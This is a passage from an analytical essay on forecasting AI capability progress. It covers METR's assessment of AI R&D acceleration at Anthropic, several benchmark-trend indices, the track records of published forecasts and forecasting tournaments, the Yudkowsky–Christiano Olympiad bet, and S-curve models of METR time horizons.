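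The other break is in Anthropic's internal data, which METR staff examined at the company for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The main public evidence is an index, the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

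With models from all developers included, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers.

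Observers disagreed about whether the data showed a lasting change in slope or one big jump with the Mythos models, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump followed by growth at the old rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they continue along a steeper line. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

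dprkay's fit, with both a jump and a steeper slope, lies between these two views. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow researchers time to make use of it, raises it from 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one. The result also depends on which models count. Without the Mythos models, the recent AECI trend is 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models alone rise by 27 to 29. These rates can't both continue for long, because the weaker family would overtake the stronger one. dprkay suspects that some of the weaker family's fast growth is a temporary catch-up, as its models learn from Mythos.

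A lasting change in slope seems more likely than a jump alone, but its size could easily be 1.5 instead of 1.9. dprkay also points out that benchmark designers' reactions to new models could make the index tend toward straight lines, and that the error bars are large enough for the apparent pattern to be noise.

In a November 2026 addition to the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance caused the more recent acceleration. On this account, the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI's models, and progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If AI assistance had produced a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be advancing at about four times its original rate, but it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have had the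 same cause as the earlier one, large-scale reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's scores fit the first part of this argument. Anthropic's best score rose about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with no obvious change in 2024. It then rose 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Across all companies, the reasoning line stayed close to 14 points a year, and by 1 September no model had beaten Fable 5's record. The scores can't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up, and the evidence that might settle the question is probably in the redacted material.

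### When each measure could have raised an alarm

None of these measures could have predicted o1, because a trend line is fitted only to models that already exist. Any warning had to come from studying training methods, as Davidson and colleagues did in 2023.

Noticing the jump was much easier. OpenAI's scores in mathematics and coding showed it on the day of the release, though only for those subjects. The ECI would have taken three months to show it. On Epoch AI's non-reasoning line, the 90 percent range for the next record extended to 137.7 in September 2024, so o1-mini, at 136.6, was not clearly unusual. In December, o1 scored 142.7, above the range's upper limit of 139.2.

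An observer could not have distinguished a single jump from faster growth until about April 2025. If the index had returned to growing at 6.4 points a year after September 2024, it would have reached about 141 by then. o3 scored 147, which suggests a steeper slope or a second jump. But this reconstruction uses an index that Epoch AI had not yet built and a trend line it fitted later. METR was the first to notice a change in a broad measure. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues remarked that time horizons seemed to have grown faster since 2024, though they had data from only about six models.

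| Measure | Change | First warning | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tests in mathematics and coding | Jump in September 2024 | Same day | Same day, for those tests |
| METR time horizon | Faster growth since 2024 | March 2025 | Early 2026 |
| ECI | Faster growth since 2024 | December 2024, in hindsight | Around the end of 2025 |
| WeirdML V2 | None found | None | None |
| Pretraining loss | Faster fall since February 2026, none in 2024 | None for reasoning models | November 2026 |
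| AECI | Faster growth since October 2025 | By September 2026 | November 2026, with disputed size |
| TasteVal compute multiplier | Faster growth since December 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Not yet repeated by others |

It took more than a year after o1-preview to confirm a lasting change, and about as long to confirm Anthropic's acceleration. Insiders had earlier clues. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. But access to a company's data does not guarantee a prompt warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement almost four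 months later.

The next change in the trend may be harder to confirm with time horizons. When METR released version 1.1, it acknowledged that the newest models already succeeded on most of its tasks. The revision narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper limit was still 2.3 times the central estimate. At a doubling every 89 days, that gap equals more than three months of progress, so a single new model could be well ahead of the trend without METR being able to show it.

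## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Epoch AI drew its trend lines after the models were released. A forecast published beforehand is a stricter test, because its author can't adjust it to fit the outcome. Several such forecasts can now be checked, some from formulas fitted to earlier models and others from people's judgement. Those made before reasoning models appeared were mostly too low. But few of them were based on pretraining compute, so their errors are only indirect evidence about forecasts that were.

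### Six formulas

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarise two attempts from 2024 to predict test scores by formula. David Owen used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. He could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues looked for a general factor behind many tests using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, PC-1, accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. They could convert compute into PC-1 only within one family of models, so forecasts made that way omit improvements in method between families and tend to be too low.

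Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods in February 2025. Two of them predict a score directly from x, which is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute:

score = σ(ax + b)

The other four first predict an intermediate measure z, and then predict the score from z:

z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f)

Here z is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ecx + ed + f), the same kind of S curve as the direct method, with the log-odds of the score rising linearly with x. The intermediate step can still help because it uses more data. The researchers fitted the first equation only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or model trained with less compute) had beaten, but they fitted the S curve to all the models in their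 data.

They also adjusted the compute figures, because developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla recipe. They treated each model as having used the least compute that could have reached its loss. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model with a better balance of parameters and training text would reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^23, so the formula uses the smaller figure.

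The test used 38 models from a public leaderboard and their scores on six benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group from all the earlier ones, the same expanding-window method that Epoch AI later used. They measured the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

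They first checked how well each quantity predicts a model's score when the quantity's value is already known. PC-1 had the lowest error at 0.068, followed by Elo at 0.080, compute at 0.102 and release date at 0.146. To keep the test fair, they calculated PC-1 without the benchmark they were predicting. They then tested the six complete methods on frontier models only.

| Route to the score | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
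|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the two best complete methods started from it. A likely reason is that the first test covered every model. Developers release weak, small models in the same month as strong, large ones, so the date is a poor guide to any one of them, while compute helps to tell them apart. At the frontier, the date is more informative because training budgets grow and data and methods improve over time, whereas compute reflects only the budgets. Pimpale and colleagues give a similar explanation, although they call it speculation.

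The advantage of release date over compute isn't certain. Compute was slightly better in the direct method, and the difference through PC-1 is only 0.023. Few frontier models were available to test, and some test periods lasted only two months. The formulas were tested over short periods when training methods were changing slowly, so the results don't show how well the formulas would work after a new method was introduced.

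### Predictions for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then predicted scores on three harder tests by estimating Elo from release date and scores from Elo. Using PC-1 instead of Elo was slightly more accurate, but many public frontier models lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires, while nearly all had Elo ratings. They used dates rather than compute because developers had mostly stopped disclosing compute. Even so, most of the models used to make the forecast had improved mainly through pretraining.

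Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests, and RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and a score of 1 matches that of human experts.

The first two tests each had two forecasts. The lower one assumed a simple set-up that gives the model a command line, Python and a file editor. The higher one was based on the best public results, which often came from systems built for the particular test. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62.2 percent in the best public system known to use it. Epoch AI later collected the best scores at the end of 2025.

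| Test | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best public systems | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

The outcomes are the best published scores, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column. Its forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the only available forecast was 0.40 too low.

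The paper also predicts when models will reach a higher score on each test, so we can convert these errors into time. Its curve for Cybench goes from 66 percent in January 2026 to 90 percent in December. If log-odds rise steadily between those dates, the curve reaches 82 percent in about July 2026, so the actual result was roughly six months early. The same calculation for RE-Bench, using the paper's assumed maximum score of 1.67, puts a score of 1.13 in about June 2027, nearly a year and a half after a model achieved it. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were about three months behind the forecast. These figures are rough because the paper used slightly different procedures to estimate the later dates and the January scores.

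The RE-Bench error is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. The forecast relied on METR's scores for eight models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that it might be too low because METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models. The outcome, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks, but the missing tasks can't explain the whole gap. To bring the average down to 0.73, Gemini would have had to score −0.27 on each of them, which is worse than leaving the starting code unchanged. The result fell near the early end of the paper's 95 percent interval for reaching expert level, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

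The paper left out the scaling of inference compute that had begun with o1, and said this might make its forecasts too conservative. Two of the three errors fit that warning, but the error on SWE-bench Verified doesn't, even though software repairs can be checked automatically and should therefore suit reasoning models. The formula assumed that scores could rise to 100 percent, which was probably too generous. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems are faulty, and found that all the models it had run had together solved 87 percent of the benchmark. The forecast for a single system was as high as that combined total.

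Relying on Elo ratings could also have made the formula slow to reflect the new models' gains. Chatbot Arena users judge all kinds of conversation, including the kinds of language tasks on which o1-preview had shown no clear advantage. An improvement confined to technical subjects would therefore raise Elo less than it would raise scores on technical tests. Pimpale and colleagues did not test for this effect.

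### The 2022 tournament

People can consider developments that no formula includes, such as a promising new training method. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could win prizes for good explanations. They submitted their final forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

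By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four on AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
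| Result achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, superforecasters by more. The four questions are not independent evidence, because one wrong belief about the speed of AI progress would affect the forecasts on all of them.

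Reasoning models can't explain all of these errors. They probably matter most for the Olympiad, and they raised MATH scores a great deal. But o1 barely improved on GPT-4o on MMLU, and superforecasters gave the MMLU result a lower probability than the MATH result. Much of their error on MMLU must therefore have come from underestimating ordinary progress in language models.

The record on MATH had also jumped before reasoning models existed. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva raised it from about 7 to 50 percent by training further on technical text and taking a majority vote over many answers. Forecasters in the tournament could have seen this as a recent example of a large gain from methods other than a bigger pretraining run.

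At least one forecast about these tests was too high. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (elifland, 2022) asked about the hard part of QuALITY. The crowd forecast 80.6, and the result was 69.7. The tournament may have used a different part of the dataset or a different scoring rule, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

#### What the forecasters assumed about compute

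The participants' errors are not strong evidence against using pretraining curves to predict scores, because their forecasts show that they didn't project training compute correctly and then apply such a curve. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. As Hadshar (2023) points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date was already above that figure in 2023. Many participants had multiplied what they believed to be the current cost by a modest factor.

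The forecasters' longer-range predictions were even more cautious. From 2024 to 2050, they expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. At those rates, the compute of the largest run would grow about 29 percent a year, whereas training compute had recently been growing about fourfold a year. The forecasters may have expected growth to start fast and then slow sharply, which would give a low average. Still, putting their 2024 figure into a correct scaling curve would have predicted scores that were too low.

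The superforecasters also gave little weight to models based on compute. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimates how much compute would be enough to train an AI that transforms the economy, and when developers could afford it. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' own assumptions about prices, spending and efficiency into this model, it gave about a 35 percent chance that enough compute would be available by 2070. Asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by that year. Part of the difference comes from their strict definition, which required world output to grow by more than 15 percent in one year. But the difference is ninefold, which suggests that most of them did not believe compute alone would be enough.

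The teams' written explanations support this. Hadshar quotes many of them in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). Some participants cited the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger versions of existing systems will be enough to reach general intelligence. Others expected scaling to fail without a fundamental breakthrough, or noted that past predictions about AI had been too optimistic. One team argued that each earlier AI method had advanced quickly and then reached its limits, a pattern that a simple trend line would hide.

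These explanations concern the arrival of general AI rather than scores on MATH or the Olympiad, so we don't know how the same people reasoned about those tests. Participants who thought AI needed a new method generally took this as a reason to expect slow progress, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough. The same assumption could have affected forecasts of the test scores. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards was a new method, and it arrived within two years.

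#### Comparison with simple rules

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not beat the extended trend.

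This result covers all 38 questions, and applying it to the AI questions alone would be a mistake. Many of the others asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on these. On AI tests, a rule of no change would have done far worse than the superforecasters. A trend line might have beaten them, but the published summary doesn't give separate figures for AI.

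The participants overestimated how quickly green hydrogen would become cheaper and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their errors on AI therefore seem specific to that subject. Superforecasters' good record in politics and economics gave them no advantage, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

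### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already disagreed about the Olympiad question. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, so that powerful systems would follow slightly weaker ones that people had time to notice. Yudkowsky thought abrupt jumps were more likely. After a long exchange in November 2021, they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years.

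*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, under conditions like those for human contestants. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but he said that a bronze or silver medal would not surprise him.

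In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano agreed.

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so the win favors Yudkowsky by a factor of two, or one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92 percent against 84 percent). Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favor Yudkowsky two to one, at least if the bet were a good test of their wider views. Christiano doubted that it was, because each of them had spent only a short time on the question.

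He had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to AI far beyond human ability, from 30 to 50 percent. He would conclude that progress depended more on engineering effort and less on a slow, smooth increase in scale. The result would be only one bit of evidence about the forecasters themselves, but it would lead to large changes in his view of how AI worked.

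Christiano had added that he would move in the same direction but less far if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. In 2025 both companies' models failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest. Google's AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but Christiano's rule counted the third problem as the hardest that year because it was in combinatorics and the sixth was in algebra. AlphaProof did not solve the third problem, so his 4 percent forecast held up in both years.

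#### Silver in 2024

AlphaProof is a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. With a companion program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. According to Epoch AI, it took several days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

The silver result and the gold results a year later came from different methods, so they should not be treated as points on one line. AlphaProof could only write formal mathematics, whereas the 2025 winners were language models that wrote ordinary proofs. Each approach advanced quickly, but going from silver to gold in a year looks much smoother than going from nothing to gold. A chart of the best Olympiad result by year would therefore hide the change of method, just as a chart of scores over time can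 hide a slowdown in pretraining.

Christiano thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth, because there was almost no earlier trend to extend and companies had invested little in theorem proving. Smooth progress is most likely in areas where many people are already working hard, because they will have found the easy gains. In a neglected area, one well-funded effort can produce a jump without contradicting his general view.

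Christiano was also uneasy about the bet because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. A commenter on the post said most people who work in deep learning would put the probability above 16 percent. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would take his side, but he wasn't sure. If the commenter was right, many people who didn't share Yudkowsky's expectations about abrupt change would have won the same bet.

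#### How hard the 2025 problems were

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about new abilities. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. He gave the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the unsolved one 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 on an American contest that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had one. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

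The result was also partly luck. In seven of the previous ten years, contestants needed five full solutions for gold. If the third problem had been as hard as usual, the same models might have solved only four and finished with silver, and Christiano would have won. The answer to a yes-or-no question about a medal can depend on one problem, so it is weaker evidence than a score on a larger test.

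Epoch AI's predictions from shortly before the contest give some idea of how surprising the result was. It gave a 60 percent chance that some language model would solve three problems, but only a 5 percent chance that one would either solve the third or sixth problem or find a creative solution. The models solved the third problem, but Epoch AI had assumed it would be hard, as it usually is, so its estimate of the models' abilities may still have been about right. It also gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold, so a gold medal for some AI system would not have surprised it, but it did not expect a general-purpose language model to solve five problems.

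Epoch AI regards the models' reliability as a real advance. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and each wrote five proofs without a logical gap. No program can check proofs written in ordinary language, so the models succeeded at a task less suited to the usual reinforcement learning on final answers.

Epoch AI compares the models of July 2025 with those of the previous few months, but the bet was about progress since 2021, when language models could not do Olympiad mathematics at all. The new training methods had also produced the earlier systems that made the July result unremarkable, so a forecaster in 2021 would have needed to predict those systems too. The low difficulty of the 2025 problems therefore only partly excuses the 8 percent forecast and hardly excuses the superforecasters' 2.3 percent.

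### Forecasts made once o3 was known

In a survey run around the end of 2024 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted several results for the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the organisers updated the starting scores several weeks in. The table gives the median forecasts. OSWorld is a set of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

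| Test | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | No change listed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | No change listed | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. These forecasts look much better than those from the 2022 tournament, and the misses went in both directions.

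Many participants evidently thought about how the new models worked. Those who forecast high scores on RE-Bench argued that its problems give fast feedback and suit reasoning models, and that companies would train for such tasks. Some made similar arguments about SWE-bench Verified. Others relied on the shape of the S curve and expected scores to approach a test's maximum quickly once they had entered the steep part.

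Few of the people who explained their Cybench forecasts extended the existing trend. Several believed that companies would hesitate to publish high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity contests might also be good at attacks. They were predicting what companies would report as well as what models could do, and no measure of training or capability would have corrected their mistake about reporting.

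#### Two errors that cancelled on FrontierMath

The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. Its starting score of 24 percent came from the version of o3 that OpenAI announced, but the released version scored only about 10 percent. The median forecast of 40 percent implied a gain of 16 points from the announced score, while the actual gain by December, measured from the released version, was about 31 points.

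Participants who started from 24 percent therefore overestimated the capability of models users would soon have and underestimated how much models would improve afterwards, and the two errors almost exactly cancelled out. Those who answered before the update started from 2 percent, and some of them must have expected a very large rise. The median combines both groups, so it is hard to tell how much participants had learned from o3.

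#### Revenue and public concern

The same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the gap arose because the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that amount, at the high end of the growth participants assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

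The revenue error is notable because these forecasters expected rapid progress in AI. Half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Knowing about o3 helped them predict scores on technical tests, but they still misjudged how much customers would pay.

### Did forecasts recover?

Forecasters may miss a new method and then recover once they know about it. In 2022, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 10 percent to results that happened, while at the end of 2024 the median participant's forecasts were close to the actual results on several tests. Epoch AI's trend lines also did better when they included reasoning models, after those fitted only to earlier models failed to predict o1's performance.

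The comparison between the tournament and the survey has two serious weaknesses. One is that the tournament asked people to forecast two or three years ahead and the survey asked for only one, so errors in the survey had less time to grow. On a test whose log-odds rise by 1.5 a year, a forecaster who assumes a rate of 1 is wrong by 0.5 after one year and by 1.5 after three. If the score starts at 50 percent, the error is about 9 percentage points after one year but about 4 after three, because the score is then near its maximum. But the forecaster would assign a much lower probability to the actual score at three years than at one if their range of uncertainty did not widen to match the larger log-odds error.

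The other weakness is that different people took part. The AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three quarters of its participants reported some experience in AI, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Even in 2022, people with these views would probably have predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did. The tournament's AI experts, who were more like the AI Digest's participants, gave the actual results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did.

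Some evidence suggests that forecasters' general outlook on AI did not decide how accurate they were. Survey participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. This comparison doesn't extend to superforecasters, because 90 percent of the survey's participants expected such machines by 2040.

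The formula that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 is a more useful comparison. It covers nearly the same period as the survey and three of the same tests, but does not account for the new way of scaling inference. The formula was slightly closer than the survey respondents on two of the tests. It predicted 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 66 percent on Cybench, while respondents predicted 88 and 62 percent. Respondents were much closer on RE-Bench, where they predicted 1.1, the formula predicted 0.73, and the outcome was 1.13.

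If knowledge of reasoning models were the main reason for the survey's accuracy, respondents should have beaten the formula more consistently. They clearly beat it on only one test, where the formula relied on scores that METR had made little effort to raise. That result might reflect their understanding of reasoning models, or just their expectation that someone would try harder to raise those scores. The formula's higher forecasts did include recent results from public leaderboards, so they incorporated some information about the newest systems.

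The short horizon and up-to-date starting scores therefore probably explain much of the apparent recovery. Someone who knew o3's score on a test in December 2024 had already seen the jump and only had to predict the next year's progress. To separate the effect of knowing the score from that of the short horizon, the same people would have to make one-year forecasts before and after a new method appears.

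## Models of progress through successive methods

A long trend already includes the effects of methods that were new when they arrived, which gives people who forecast from trends a good answer to the charge that they miss new methods. METR's time horizons begin with GPT-2 in February 2019. Since then, developers have introduced instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), chain-of-thought prompting (asking it to write out its steps) and programs that let it use tools, and the horizon has doubled about every seven months on average. A series that starts before 2017 also includes the effect of the Transformer, the network design behind almost all later language models. Extending such a trend assumes that new methods will keep arriving about as often, and helping about as much, as before. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute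 METR's forecast but interpret it the same way, as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue to sustain exponential progress.

This answer applies to trends in capability over time, but not to trends in compute alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers quadruple their compute every year, which adds 4 points to an index, and that better methods add another 4. A chart against dates shows 8 points a year. A chart against compute shows 8 points for each fourfold increase, but it includes the gains from methods only because methods and compute grew together. If a new method then adds 12 points in a year when compute stays flat, extrapolating from dates would predict a gain of 8 points, and extrapolating from compute would predict none. OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 was close to this case. Controlled scaling laws exclude even the past gains from methods. Hoffmann and colleagues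 deliberately kept the method fixed while they varied compute, so the slope of their curve reflects compute alone.

Even over a long period, the defence relies on few events. Suppose four major methods, including reasoning models, arrived between GPT-2 and the end of 2025. The count is arbitrary, but if methods arrive at random, four in just under seven years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every six years to one every eight months (95 percent interval). A long trend can therefore give a fair average and still predict the next two years poorly.

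Forecasts based on the new method were not always more accurate than those that extended the old trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring the horizon to about 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. Extending the old trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 30 minutes in October 2024 gives 1.3 hours, which is too low but closer.

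The long-run trend predicted progress less well in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of a 24-hour median horizon by the end of the year. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

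### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues propose that recent growth only looks exponential because one method took over as another ran out. They split a model's time horizon h into a base capability b and a reasoning capability r, each of which follows an S-curve over time t:

h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

The base covers pretraining and ordinary later training. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. γ₁ sets the scale, and γ₂ sets how much reasoning can eventually multiply the base. Each S-curve has a turning point, where it reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's results for 15 frontier models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In their fit, the base reached its turning point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was forecast to reach its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's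 exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. They present this forecast as a plausible alternative and leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive.

They support the idea with a theorem about a simpler formula, a plain product of k S-curves whose turning points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before time zero, f grows roughly like e^(kx). Growth weakens as each curve passes its turning point. After the last turning point, f is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

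The theorem cannot explain why progress sped up. The proportional growth rate of a single logistic curve σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which falls from 1 towards 0 as x increases. When curves are multiplied, their growth rates add, and a sum of falling rates also falls. The product therefore gets steadily less steep on a logarithmic chart like METR's, but the measured horizon has grown faster since 2024.

The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted can produce an acceleration because of its "1 +". In the example below, the base curve reaches its inflection point in year 0 and the reasoning curve in the middle of year 1. The other values, which are invented, are a steepness of 1.2 for the base and 3 for reasoning, with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 30.

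| Year | Base b | Reasoning r | Horizon b(1 + 30r) | Growth over the year | Growth of the plain product b × 30r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.083 | 0.00003 | 0.083 | | |
| −1 | 0.231 | 0.0006 | 0.235 | 2.8 times | 56 times |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.665 | 2.8 times | 43 times |
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.182 | 4.97 | 7.5 times | 26 times |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.818 | 23.4 | 4.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.989 | 29.9 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

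In a plain product, a model with almost no reasoning has almost no capability, so reasoning must have been growing explosively for years before anyone noticed it. With the "1 +" term, such a model keeps its base capability, and reasoning starts to matter only when 30r is no longer small compared with 1. Growth is fastest around year 1, before reasoning reaches its turning point. For any positive γ₂, the peak in growth comes before the turning point, so in the fitted model reasoning's contribution to growth must have started to shrink before June 2026.

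The data give little support for the date of the base's turning point. Of the 15 models, the last without reasoning training was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the supposed turn. After that, the fit's estimates of the base come from reasoning models, in which base and reasoning are already multiplied together. A permanent plateau in the base also fits badly with OpenAI's loss record, in which pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026.

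### The plateau and the horizons measured in 2026

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of base and reasoning models together, and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had put the turning point of such a curve far in the future. The choice of error explains part of the disagreement. The single S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve's typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes by a factor of two adds no more to the error than missing GPT-5's by 4 percent, so fitting the newest few horizons determines the shape of the curve.

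METR objects more generally to such fits because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. But this resemblance also makes a good exponential fit weak evidence against a ceiling.

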